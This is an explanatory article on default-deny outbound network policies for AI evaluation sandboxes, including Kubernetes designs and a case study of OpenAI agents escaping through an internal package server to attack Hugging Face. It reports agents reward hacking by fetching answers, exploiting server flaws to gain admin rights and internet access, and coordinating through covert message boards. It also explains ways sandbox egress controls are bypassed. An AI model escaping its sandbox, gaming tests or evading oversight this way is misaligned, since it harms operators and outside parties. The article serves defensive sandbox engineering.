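# Default-deny outbound network policies for AI evaluation sandboxes and agent runtimes, and how exceptions accumulate

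## What an outbound network policy does for a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment for running code that its operator does not trust. In AI work, a language model usually writes that code, and the sandbox contains any damage the code does. Developers use sandboxes to train models on programming tasks, to test what models can do, and to let coding assistants work on files without risk to the rest of the machine.

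Much of this code comes from agents, which are programs that run a language model in a loop. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes how an agent receives a goal, reasons over the text in its context, selects a tool, observes the result and repeats until it decides that the goal is met. The tool may be a web search, a database query or a command line inside a sandbox. The agent runtime is the software and machines that run the loop, carry out the tool calls and set the agent's limits.

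Egress is network traffic that leaves the sandbox, whether to the internet or to internal services of the organisation that runs it. Isolating the file system does not restrict egress, so operators need a separate policy for it. The strictest policy permits no egress, but most working sandboxes have to fetch or contact something. A default-deny policy blocks every outbound connection unless a rule expressly permits it. The allowlist is the list of permitted destinations, sometimes restricted to certain methods and paths. An exception is any outbound path permitted under such a policy, whether or not anyone recorded it as one. For example, a name server that every sandbox may query is an exception even if it isn't on any list.

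### The path of a request

Suppose a script in a sandbox has to download a package, a ready-made library of code, from pypi.org, Python's public package registry. The download takes four steps, and each exposes different information to whoever controls the network.

The script starts with a domain name, but networks deliver traffic to numerical addresses, so the sandbox asks a resolver, a server that translates names into addresses. An operator who runs the resolver can see every name the sandbox looks up and refuse to answer for names that are not on the allowlist. The *Secure Domain Name System (DNS) Deployment Guide*, which the US standards institute NIST revised in March 2026, treats DNS as a possible place to enforce security policy. In AWS's *Network architecture*, a sample design for agents, the resolver either logs or blocks each query for an unlisted domain. Refusing a lookup does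 not itself block a connection, because a program that already has the address does not need the lookup.

Next, the sandbox opens a connection to the address, which a packet filter, the simplest kind of firewall, can block. NIST's *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (2009) says that such a filter checks the source and destination addresses, the protocol, the direction of travel and usually the ports. It does not examine the contents. It covers every protocol, not only web traffic, but addresses are a poor substitute for domain names. The hosting company Vercel notes in describing its own sandbox firewall that a handful of addresses serve thousands of domains. A rule that admits one site may therefore admit others at the same address. The addresses behind a name also change.

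The two ends then agree on encryption through a handshake under TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. The client's first message normally includes the server's name in plain text, so equipment on the path can check the name against the allowlist without decrypting anything. This equipment is often an egress proxy, a server that all outbound requests must pass through and that applies the policy to each one. The proxy makes two separate connections, one with the sandbox and one with the destination. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes such a proxy for coding agents. The proxy checks the name against a list of blocked domains, then against the allowlist, and answers everything else with error code 403. It cannot distinguish a download from an upload to the same host.

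Even the server name may soon be harder to read. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, an internet standard published by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues in March 2026, defines a way to encrypt it, so that an observer sees only an outer name belonging to the hosting provider. The DNS lookup and the IP address may still reveal the destination. For managed networks, the standard mentions switching the feature off or decrypting the traffic as remedies.

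The HTTP request itself comes last, inside the encryption. It holds a method (GET to fetch, POST to send), a path, headers that often include credentials, and sometimes a body. Only a proxy that decrypts the traffic can read these. The proxy presents its own certificate in place of the real server's, decrypts the request, applies its rules and sends the request on over a new encrypted connection. Programs in the sandbox will reject the substitute certificate unless they trust the authority that signed it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore describes installing a custom certificate authority in the system's trust store and in the separate stores of individual language runtimes. Decryption allows much finer rules. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model by reinforcement learning, the rules match host, path and method. However, the proxy also handles every credential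 unencrypted, which makes it a valuable target for attackers.

| Control point | What it can read | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Resolver | The domain name in a lookup | An answer to the lookup |
| Packet filter | Addresses, protocol, ports, direction | A connection of any protocol, by address and port |
| Egress proxy without decryption | The host name | A connection to a named host |
| Egress proxy with decryption | The whole request and response | A single request, by method, path, credential or content |

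Operators combine these controls because a proxy can check only the traffic that reaches it. A policy is effective only if all traffic passes through the enforcement point, a principle that *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) takes from older research on centrally managed networks. In *Permission Denied* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents in hardened environments, a firewall rule tied to the agent's user account rejects any traffic that avoids the proxy, including traffic from programs the agent starts. The proxy allows traffic to 205 domains and to the endpoint of the agent's model vendor. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a simpler way to force all traffic through a proxy. The sandbox has no network connection of its own, only a local socket to a proxy running outside it.

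Name filters and resolvers also compensate for each other's gaps. A filter that reads names in handshakes can miss a connection made directly to an IP address, but a resolver that refuses the lookup doesn't return that address. HKU SPACE's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026), which reproduces an AWS post, recommends using both for this reason.

### Four harms

The most familiar harm from outbound access is data leaks. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tricked a colleague into starting the company's coding agent with a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The prompt included an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the model's built-in defences had nothing to detect because the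 instruction came from the user. A file boundary around the credentials and a block on the outgoing request would have protected them. One prompt in one exercise can't establish a general failure rate, but it does show that a defence based on the user's intentions can fail when the user has been tricked.

A second reason applies to training and testing. The solution to a test problem may already be public, for example when the task is to fix a bug that an open-source project fixed years ago. A model with network access can then score well by downloading the answer, which is a form of reward hacking. The *Avalon-M1* policy allows Go packages in general, but rules placed before that permission block the repository the task came from and every copy of it. A network policy can prevent only some of this cheating. Anthropic has also caught Claude looking for the answers to a coding test in the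 project's version history, which a model can read without a network connection if it is stored inside the sandbox.

Agents can also harm outside systems and people who had no part in the experiment. The *Beam Model Technical Report* mentions harm from an agent's behaviour and harm from the volume of its requests. OpenAI agents under evaluation caused the first kind in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. The second kind can happen without anyone intending it, because a large training run may send the same query from many sandboxes at once.

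Outbound connections can also bring in harmful content. A package may contain malicious code, and a web page may contain instructions that the model follows as though its user had given them, which is known as prompt injection. Podala Narasimha observes that even a log line or support ticket can become a command this way. Anthropic notes that the usual software checks, such as fixing a version and verifying a signature, apply to code but not to these instructions. An allowlist reduces the number of sources but does not make their content safe. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation warns that the tool's network filter restricts domains and does not otherwise inspect traffic, so a malicious package on a permitted registry would get through.

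Better model training has not made network policies unnecessary. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5 to 6% of cases after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. This is a strong result, but a poor guarantee for an operator whose agents run all day and face persistent attackers. A network rule applies the same restrictions regardless of what text has steered the model.

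Tran and colleagues write that the rule can stop an agent from reaching an unapproved destination, but not from sending too much to an approved one. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, needed access to the company's own API. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload a user's documents to someone else's account through the same API. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was approved. Anthropic fixed this with a decrypting proxy that passes only requests carrying the session's own token. The company now thinks of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant" that gives access to every function the host offers.

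### Default-deny, blocklists and disconnection

A blocklist does the reverse of default-deny: it names forbidden destinations and permits the rest. Its appeal is that it blocks almost no legitimate work. But somebody has to foresee every bad destination, and anyone can register a new domain at any time. AWS sells categories of sites that it updates so that customers don't have to track new registrations, but even a diligent supplier will lag behind them. Blocklists are useful inside a default-deny policy for excluding specific destinations from a broad permission. For example, GitHub's proxy checks its blocklist first, so an operator can allow all subdomains of a company's site except the internal one.

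Full disconnection is the other extreme. The developers of Avalon-M1 switched off network access wherever they could, and Podala Narasimha likewise gives code sandboxes no external egress as a rule. The agent then can't install a package during the task, download a trained model, or do work whose purpose is to use a live service. It can still call the language model if its loop runs outside the sandbox, because those calls don't pass through the sandbox's network. Operators can also include the most common packages in the sandbox's starting image.

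A default-deny policy lets a sandbox do work that would be impossible with no network access, provided that someone can list the destinations beforehand. It suits a coding agent that needs two registries, but not a research agent that has to open whatever pages a search turns up, an example from the sandbox vendor Blaxel's *How to add outbound allow-listing and egress control to an agent sandbox*. For tasks that need the wider internet, Podala Narasimha proposes an inspecting proxy and human approval. NIST was already recommending default-deny for ordinary firewalls in 2009, and the case for it is stronger when the program behind the firewall chooses its own next step. Default-deny also means that someone must request an exception whenever a task needs a new destination.

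### Transitive reach

An allowlist records what a sandbox may contact directly. The services on it have connections of their own. Transitive reach is what a sandbox can reach indirectly, through the connections of a service that it is allowed to contact. For security purposes, then, the reach of a sandbox is its allowlist plus the reach of every listed service that it could take over:

reach(S) = allowlist(S) ∪ reach(v₁) ∪ reach(v₂) ∪ …

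where S is the sandbox and v₁, v₂ and so on are the listed services that code in S could take over. The definition repeats itself at each step, since a captured service may open the way to another.

Three nodes are enough to show the effect:

sandbox → package server → internet

What a sandbox can reach under a given allowlist depends on what the allowed hosts can reach. For example, a sandbox's allowlist might have one entry, an internal package server that may contact the whole internet to fetch packages. Anyone who reads only the sandbox's rules will conclude that it is offline. But if code in the sandbox can make the server send arbitrary requests, the sandbox can reach the server and the internet. If the server's own outbound connections are limited to two public registries, the sandbox can reach only the server, those registries, and anything behind them that could be compromised. If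 the server is filled with packages in advance and then disconnected, the sandbox can reach only the server.

"Take over" also covers partial control. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) defines server-side request forgery as a weakness that lets someone induce a server to send requests to places that the server can reach and the requester cannot. The server otherwise keeps running as before. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its own authority on behalf of a party that has none.

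According to *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026), a security analysis by the software-development company GitLab, people who draw up allowlists usually judge each entry by the data that could leave through it. An internal package server easily passes that test because it belongs to the organisation and receives little beyond package names, but the test overlooks the server's own connections. A public file-sharing site may have no route into the organisation's network and still accept any document a sandbox sends. Each exception therefore needs to be judged by both what could leave through the destination and what the destination can reach. Anthropic's fix for Cowork addressed both, with a new proxy that checks the token and removes the means of asking Anthropic's servers to fetch something on the agent's behalf.

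The "could take over" part of the definition is hard to apply because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a service. The package server in the July intrusion had previously unknown flaws, which the agents found. GitLab advises operators to treat any internal service that an untrusted workload can reach as though it faced the internet, which amounts to assuming that the workload could take over every service on the allowlist. That assumption is pessimistic for a small, well-tested service, but it seems about right for complicated software with an administrative interface and a route to the outside. A single new allowlist entry for such software can therefore add a whole network to the sandbox's reach.

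The cases of 2025 and 2026 bear on how operators build a policy that no connection can bypass, why exceptions accumulate once the policy is in force, and how to check that those exceptions and the connections they allow are still intended.

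## A reference design: default-deny for agents on Kubernetes

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs in containers across a group of machines, called a cluster. It starts the containers in small units called pods. Each pod has its own network address, so an operator can apply a network policy to one agent without affecting the others.

### From deny-all to three permissions

The reference architecture that Podala Narasimha published in October 2026 puts the agent and its sandbox in separate pods. The agent's pod runs the loop and calls the model. The sandbox pod runs the code that the model writes, and it normally has no outbound access. The paper is a design study that reports no measurements and no attempts to break the design, so its sample policies are an untested starting point.

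The policy begins by denying all traffic to and from the agent's pod. It then adds three outbound permissions:

1. DNS lookups, on port 53, at the cluster's own name server.
2. Connections on port 8080 to the agent gateway, a server that stands between the agent and its tools.
3. Encrypted connections on port 443 to one model endpoint, which in the sample is Amazon's Bedrock service in a single US region.

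The sample's first permission is broader than necessary. It lets the agent look up any name on the internet, although the agent needs only two names under the other two rules, and lookups can be used to send data out.

The gateway adds the most to the agent's transitive reach, because the tool servers behind it hold credentials to read logs, propose configuration changes or restart services. The gateway checks which agent is making a request, which tool it wants to use and with which arguments. It can forward a request to restart a service and refuse one that would cut the service to zero running copies. The agent's reach through the tool servers is a good reason to give each server its own narrow rights, as the architecture does.

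No rule allows traffic to the API server, through which people and programs control the cluster. This protects the network policies themselves. Kubernetes stores them as ordinary objects that anyone with sufficient rights can edit through the API server, so an agent that could reach it with a stolen token might lift its own restrictions. Podala Narasimha adds a check at the API server that rejects certain changes from agents even if they bypass the gateway. The sample check covers only two kinds of workload, not network policies, so an operator would also have to make sure that no agent or tool server has the right to edit those policies.

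### Domain names in place of addresses

The third permission names a host, which an ordinary Kubernetes network policy cannot do. Such a policy matches only IP address ranges, as Kubernetes' *Per-Identity Egress Allowlisting with Cilium FQDN Policy* explains. An operator could list a cloud service's current addresses, but the agent will fail when they change. Permitting the provider's whole range instead would also let the agent reach servers that any other customer can rent.

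Cilium, a networking add-on for Kubernetes, accepts rules by domain name. When the pod looks up a permitted name, Cilium's DNS proxy reads the answer, and Cilium then lets the pod connect to the addresses in it. If the service moves, the next lookup supplies the new address and nobody has to edit the rule. Without permission to make DNS lookups, the pod can't make even an allowed connection. The Kubernetes project demonstrates a rule for GitHub with two sandboxes that try to copy the same repository. The one whose label matches the rule succeeds. The other resolves the name, but its connection times out until the operator adds a rule for its label.

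The filter still enforces domain rules by IP address, so it can follow a domain to a new address but can't tell apart domains that share one, unless something also checks the name inside the connection. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a set-up in which Cilium does this by reading the server name in the TLS handshake on port 443 and the host header on port 80. METR, which measures what AI models can do, uses this set-up in its evaluation platform, Hawk. Even a name check may be too coarse on shared infrastructure. The sandbox vendor E2B warns in *Internet access* that allowing one host name on a content delivery network or storage service can open other destinations at the same endpoint.

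Support for domain rules differs between cloud providers. According to Podala Narasimha, Google's version handles at most 50 addresses per name, and Microsoft's is a paid add-on that may slow down above roughly 1,000 requests per second per pod. Amazon's network plug-in has no domain rules, so operators install Cilium or force traffic through a proxy. AWS Labs' *Agent sandbox* likewise requires Cilium on standard Amazon clusters, but mentions a native alternative in the more automated Auto Mode. On all three clouds, an operator can instead buy a private connection to the model service, which gives the endpoint a private address that an ordinary rule can specify.

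Some clusters don't enforce network policies at all. FalkorDB's *Network policy*, from the database vendor's installation guide, warns that a cluster whose network plug-in doesn't support network policies will accept a policy but not enforce it. The policy looks the same when an administrator lists it, so the only way to tell is to attempt a forbidden connection, as the Kubernetes demonstration's test script does.

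### Port, program, method and path

A rule that names only a host gives every program in the sandbox access to everything the host offers. OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source runtime for agents, narrows this by tying each destination to particular programs. According to NVIDIA's *What is the best way to enforce least-privilege network access* (2026), a connection succeeds only if the destination and the calling program appear in the same block of the policy. Rules in NemoClaw, a related tool, have fields for host, port, program, HTTP method and path, according to NVIDIA's *How do I stop an autonomous AI agent* (2026).

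The port is the easiest of these to maintain because it rarely changes. Allowing only 443 blocks remote logins, mail and database connections to the same host. Other ports can be awkward to open. E2B's domain filter, for example, works only on ports 80 and 443, so a service on any other port needs an address rule.

Naming the program in a rule stops a downloaded tool from using a destination that the operator opened for git. NemoClaw identifies the program by its file path and a SHA256 hash of the file's contents, so replacing the file with another of the same name does not work. But an ordinary software update also changes the hash, and somebody then has to update the policy. The check is also weak when the program is a script. Python's package installer runs inside the Python interpreter, which is the file the check identifies, so a rule that allows the installer also allows any Python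 script the model writes.

HTTP methods roughly separate reading from writing. OpenShell can permit GET requests to an API and refuse POST, PATCH and DELETE. Hawk's proxy passes only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, with at most one byte of body, to hosts on its simple allowlist. METR points out that a GET request can still carry data out in its path, query or headers. Some reads also use POST, as when git downloads a repository, so Hawk has special rules for three large code-hosting sites that let agents clone repositories but not push to them. Other code-hosting sites need their own rules.

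Path rules are the most exact and take the most work to run. A Hawk rule can allow one organisation's GitHub repositories and block the millions of others on the same host. But path rules need a proxy that decrypts traffic, and METR lists many things that stop working behind one. Java clients and ssh ignore the proxy settings, so they can't connect to anything. Browsers use their own certificate store and reject the proxy's certificate. WebSockets, HTTP/2 and gRPC (a common protocol between services) don't get through. The proxy and the destination must also interpret each path the same way, so Hawk's proxy converts paths to a standard form before comparing them with the rule, and removes headers that some servers treat as the real path or method. If a website changes its URLs, the rule will break without warning.

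Each added field should therefore prevent a specific misuse. For a public download site with no accounts, restricting host, port and method may be enough. A path rule is worth the extra work for a host where the agent could post, upload or use someone else's account.

### How Inspect sets network access

The same questions arise in testing, where a single setting can determine whether a sandbox is offline. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, publishes Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations. Inspect's simplest sandbox is a Docker container.

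If the user supplies no configuration file for the containers, Inspect generates one with the line `network_mode: none`, and the container has no network. A file the user supplies replaces the generated one entirely, including that line, and Docker's default then allows outbound internet access. The UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing* documentation explains this and tells users to add the line themselves. A user who writes a file only to raise the memory limit will still give the container internet access if they leave the line out.

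For larger evaluations there is the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-k8s-sandbox*, a plug-in that runs the sandboxes on Kubernetes. METR's Hawk uses the plug-in's settings and starts from the opposite default. With nothing configured, a sandbox can reach the cluster's name server and the other containers of the same test, and nothing else. A task that needs a website lists it under `allowDomains` in its settings file, and a task that needs a range of addresses uses `allowCIDR`. Hawk also accepts files in Docker's format, with different results:

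| Network setting in the user's file | Inspect on Docker | Hawk on Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Outbound internet | No internet, unless another container in the sandbox opens it |
| `network_mode: none` | No network | No network |
| A network marked internal | Only containers on that network | Only containers on that network |
| `network_mode: bridge` | Outbound internet, through Docker's shared network | Outbound internet for the whole sandbox, except containers set to `none` |

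A file that doesn't specify network access therefore produces an offline sandbox on METR's cluster and an online one on a researcher's laptop. Moving a task from the laptop to the cluster will probably cause a visible failure, which somebody will fix, but moving it from the cluster to the laptop gives it network access without causing a failure.

A dispute in August 2026 concerned who is responsible for such settings. The startup Frontier Security was testing Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in an environment built with Inspect. The model reached GitHub, copied the benchmark's repository and searched it for solutions. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Frontier had not intentionally enabled internet access, and that the institute held users responsible for configuring the tool. The report does not identify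 the setting at fault. Both statements can be true if the framework's safe default no longer applies when users supply their own file.

Hawk also lets an operator choose who grants network access. At the standard level, a task's author opens the network in the task's own files. At the strict level, the person launching the evaluation lists the permitted hosts, and Hawk refuses a task that asks for internet access if that person has listed none. The strict level seems better for externally written tasks, since their authors cannot know what else the cluster contains.

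These settings don't cover tools that run outside the sandbox. Inspect's web search tool runs in the evaluation process, so an agent in a container with no network can still send queries to the web if the task includes that tool.

### A worked policy: two packages and one model

Suppose an agent has to analyse a spreadsheet. It needs two Python packages, pandas for the data and matplotlib for the charts, and it has to call one language model. In this example the agent's loop runs inside the sandbox, as it does with many coding agents. Python packages come from two hosts: pypi.org holds the index and files.pythonhosted.org holds the files. A careful policy with all the fields might look like this:

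| Rule | Destination and port | Program | Permitted requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cluster name server, 53 | Any | Lookups of the three hosts below |
| 2 | pypi.org, 443 | Python | GET, index pages of the needed packages |
| 3 | files.pythonhosted.org, 443 | Python | GET, any package file |
| 4 | Model endpoint, 443 | The agent program | POST, the path of one model |
| Default | Everything else, IPv4 and IPv6 | Any | None; deny and log |

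Rules 2 and 3 are harder to write than they first appear. Both packages depend on others, including numpy, so rule 2 has to list every dependency and be updated whenever the dependencies change. Rule 3 cannot usefully list packages by name because the download paths contain checksums that differ for every file, so it allows every file on the public registry.

An offline mirror removes the problem. Somebody copies the two packages and their dependencies to an internal server, checks them and disconnects the server from the internet. One internal rule then replaces the two public ones. Since the packages are known in advance, the operator can instead install them in the sandbox's starting image. This works even when all of the pod's outbound traffic is denied, because the machine that hosts the pod downloads the image and the pod's policy doesn't apply to that download. The operator then has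 to rebuild the image for every update or extra package. A local mock, which returns prepared responses, would not help here because the agent has to run the packages' real code.

For rule 4, a mock may be enough if the task tests only whether a program sends well-formed requests and handles errors. Prepared replies also make the results repeatable. The spreadsheet agent needs real replies, and its rule has a weakness that isn't obvious from the host name. Many customers share one model endpoint, so someone else's key would also work there, as in the Claude Cowork case.

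A gateway that holds the credential and adds it to the sandbox's requests reduces this risk. In Docker's agent sandboxes, a proxy on the host inserts the API keys, so their values never enter the virtual machine. OpenShell gives the agent a local address, inference.local, and forwards requests from there to the configured model. Hawk's proxy can add a credential for any permitted host, replacing the authorisation header that the sandbox sent. METR describes two remaining gaps. A key that the sandbox puts in a different header or in the query still reaches the destination, and a page that repeats request headers in its reply would give the credential to the agent. The operator therefore has to choose the permitted paths carefully.

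METR avoids the rule for model calls by running the agent's loop outside the sandbox. A trusted process calls the model and sends only commands into the sandbox, which has neither a key nor the gateway's address. This suits the spreadsheet agent, since only its loop needs the model, but would not work for tasks where the code under test must itself call a model. In either arrangement, the model provider receives whatever the agent has read, which Podala Narasimha lists among the risks the architecture cannot remove.

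Rule 1 is needed only if the sandbox has to look up names. If the packages are in the image and the agent loop runs outside the sandbox, the sandbox needs no outbound rules. If its code must call the model, it needs one rule, which allows one path on the gateway. The operator can put the gateway's address in the sandbox's local hosts file so that the sandbox doesn't have to look it up. It makes sense to look for such replacements before refining any rule, because removing a permission also removes the need to maintain its hash and path list and to review it.

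### Requirements for enforcement

A short allowlist is of little use if the agent can change or bypass it, so enforcement should be outside the agent's control. Products approach this differently. OpenShell runs its proxy inside the sandbox, where a supervisor program starts first and launches the agent as a process with reduced rights. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox enforces default-deny networking* (2026) states that the agent cannot modify or disable the proxy. That depends on the agent never gaining full administrator rights in the sandbox, and the UK AI Security Institute warns Inspect users that a capable model may gain them in its container. Hawk's most restrictive configuration runs the sandbox as a virtual machine without a network card and puts the proxy on the host machine, so even an agent with full administrator rights inside the virtual machine could reach the network only through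 the proxy.

A proxy gives weaker protection if programs can bypass it. LangWatch, which sells monitoring software for AI applications, documents this weakness for its own agent. Once an operator enables external access, a compromised agent can connect directly to an outside address, and the standard installation records the connection without blocking it. In Hawk, the network policy blocks the direct route, so a program that bypasses the proxy can't reach any external host.

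The second layer must work when the first has failed. For the gateway and the API server, Podala Narasimha proposes switching off the upper layer and checking that the lower one alone still stops the harmful action. He has not reported results, but the test applies equally well to networks. There, the two layers might be a decrypting proxy and a packet filter that permits traffic only to the proxy. A software fault in one does not disable the other, but a bad entry can affect both if the same list configures them. An operator should also know what protection remains when a layer is missing. With Hawk's proxy switched off, the simple allowlist still limits which hosts can be reached but allows every kind of request to them. In that state, Hawk refuses to launch evaluations that rely on the finer rules.

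The policy also has to block internal addresses and the cloud metadata service explicitly. Programs on a cloud machine can ask this service, usually at 169.254.169.254, for details of the machine and often for temporary credentials. Default-deny already blocks this traffic, but an explicit block keeps working after somebody adds a broad permission. On METR's clusters, such a block applies to every sandbox whatever the task requests, and covers the metadata service, a second service that issues credentials and the organisation's own network ranges. Hawk's proxy also refuses to connect if a permitted name resolves to a private address. Kubernetes advises keeping sandbox pods off the host machine's own network for the same reason.

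Blocking internal addresses can conflict with the private model connections that cloud providers sell, because those connections give the model endpoint an internal address. METR notes that its sandboxes cannot directly reach certain Amazon services for this reason. An operator who wants a private endpoint has to either make a narrow exception to the block or let only the gateway use the endpoint.

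IPv6 needs the same restrictions as IPv4. On Linux, the traditional firewall tools keep separate rules for each, so a complete set of IPv4 rules can leave IPv6 open. METR mostly avoids the problem by not offering IPv6. Hawk's proxy looks up only IPv4 addresses and returns an error for a host that has only an IPv6 address. Leaving out IPv6 is easier to check than two sets of rules, but it makes a few hosts unreachable.

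Finally, the system has to log denied requests with enough detail to identify the sandbox and the destination. In the Kubernetes demonstration, each blocked attempt increases a counter labelled with both, which can trigger an alert. Podala Narasimha regards a sudden rise in refusals at the gateway as a strong sign of prompt injection. However, METR says Hawk's best-effort request log records refusals only up to a set number and may lose entries, although enforcement does not depend on it.

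Operators also use these logs to extend the allowlist. OpenShell can load new network rules while a sandbox is running, and NVIDIA recommends starting with a minimal policy and expanding it from the record of denied connections. This is a practical way to find out what a program needs, but it means the proposed exceptions come from whatever the agent tried to reach. Fetching a missing package and following a hidden instruction may produce the same kind of log entry, so someone who knows the task has to decide which connections to allow.

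## OpenAI's package server and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face from sandboxes that had no direct connection to the internet. The sandboxes could reach a package server on OpenAI's own network to install software, and the agents got out through that server. OpenAI's August technical report describes, with dates, how this exception failed over more than two months.

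Outsiders have checked only part of that account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI let them examine the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. The agreed terms excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned fixes. OpenAI is the only source for the events of May and most of June, and for the remedies.

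### Why OpenAI allowed package installs

OpenAI ran its training and evaluation work in containers. Each run had its own container with tools such as a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer. OpenAI controlled the network separately from the container. Some workloads had no internet access, while others could install packages or do limited browsing.

The containers requested packages from an internal OpenAI server instead of public registries. The server ran JFrog's Artifactory as a pull-through cache, which fetches missing packages from the public internet on request and keeps a copy for the next client. Some workloads could also use a web cache, which gave them internet content under central controls.

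OpenAI used an internal package server to supply the packages agents needed more reliably, and with less direct contact with the outside, than public registries would have. Software companies commonly use such servers for the same reasons. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated", with network access limited to installing packages. This accurately described the containers' own connections, but the server behind them could do much more than install packages.

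The package server had its own internet connection. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the connection was only for downloading and installing packages. Agents later used it to open a bug-tracking website, so whatever was supposed to limit the server to that use did not work.

Many workloads also shared one credential for the server, so OpenAI could not tell from the credential which run had made a request, or revoke it for one run without affecting the others.

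Finally, agents could write to the server because the shared credential let them store files, although installing a package only requires reading. Withdrawing the credential did not fully solve this. Wijk and colleagues found that the minimal permissions needed to install packages still let agents leave entries in the cache that other agents could read. As they understand it, Artifactory is not designed to isolate users' activity. A pull-through cache is especially prone to this because a request for something new changes what the server stores. Two sandboxes with no permission to contact each other could therefore exchange messages through the server.

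### From the first file to internet access

OpenAI's table of events begins on 20 April, with the first known case of an agent writing a file to the server. Anyone reviewing the exception then could have asked why a credential for installing software allowed uploads, and making the credential read-only would have taken little effort.

The first known attempt to get out of the sandbox came on 8 May, during training. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, which it could not open because its sandbox had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. After long reasoning, the agent tried to make the package server fetch the files. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. Anyone reviewing the event would have had two things to correct, the task and the server's acceptance of such requests from a sandbox.

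On 12 May an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It left a note on the server asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. The next day, other agents began to find such notes and add their own, and the server became a message board. The shared credential was enough to make this possible, without any flaw in the software. Separate read-only credentials would have prevented this first board, but not the later one that agents built from cache entries.

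By 26 May, agents had internet access. Over the following weeks, they used several previously unknown flaws in the server to send requests through it and to gain administrator rights. They used the message board to pass on what they had learned.

Agents also misused the web cache on 26 May. They found six Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally made public, used them to create a repository, and set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July intrusion. However, the incident shows that the second exception was also too broad, because a service meant for retrieving web content passed on requests that created things on another company's platform. A rule that allowed only read-only request methods, like the one in METR's Hawk, would have stopped the agents from creating the repository this way.

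Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. This was probably the best opportunity to prevent the intrusion, which happened more than six weeks later. Even without understanding the flaw, OpenAI could have allowed the server to connect only to the package registries, which would have cut the agents off from most of the internet whatever method they used. But the team's observation did not reach the people who handled the server's failure in July. OpenAI now lists weak escalation of early warnings among the causes of the incident.

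The delay also mattered because OpenAI was still training the model that later led the intrusion. OpenAI reports that the message board and the route to the internet were open during this training. Agents that got round an obstacle sometimes earned a reward for completing the task, which reinforced the behaviour. In one training run, agents probed their surroundings more often over time. OpenAI found this afterwards, using automated monitors tuned to detect such behaviour, and it had no comparable run without the open server. The mechanism is still plausible, and it makes an overly broad exception worse in training than in testing, because closing the route later does not remove what the model has learned from using it.

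### The alert, the outage and the restart

On 26 June, agents in an evaluation gained administrator rights on the package server. They were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the evaluation to measure the models' full ability.

A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June because something was scanning the research network for open services. Responders traced the scanning to the evaluation and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

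That decision looks poor in hindsight, but network scanning is not surprising in a test of hacking skill, and the staff had to judge whether this case was dangerous. If the exception had been limited in writing to installing packages, both uses would have violated it, and the staff could have suspended access to the server without first deciding what the agents might do next.

The run continued for another week. By 29 June agents could run their own programs on the server, and late on 4 July their heavy use made it unavailable. The outage led responders to the unauthorised administrator account and the other changes agents had made. On 5 July OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On 5 and 6 July it also removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted the kinds of request agents could send. It also reported the flaw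 to JFrog. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

These measures removed two of the weaknesses, the shared credential and the known route to administrator rights. The rebuilt server still had an internet connection, and sandboxes could still send it requests. If OpenAI had reviewed the whole exception, it would have asked whether the evaluation needed live access to packages at all, and what would happen if agents found another flaw. It would also have collected the earlier warnings, which together were enough to show that the problem was larger than one flaw, though no one person had all of them. Staff had seen internet access in May and the message board in May and June, but the leaders responsible for the July response were not aware of the board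 or its significance.

OpenAI recorded three attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server, all of which failed. These failures were weak evidence that the server was secure, because the evaluations that followed launched tens of thousands of agents. An agent reached the bug-tracking website at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, when the rebuilt server had been online for less than two days.

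### From renewed access to the intrusion

Later on 8 July, agents set up a new message board on the server. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had used it and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

On 9 July one agent gained full administrator rights in the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. It tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's default-deny outbound controls still blocked the connection. The agent then got out through the package server, which was an exception to the default-deny rule.

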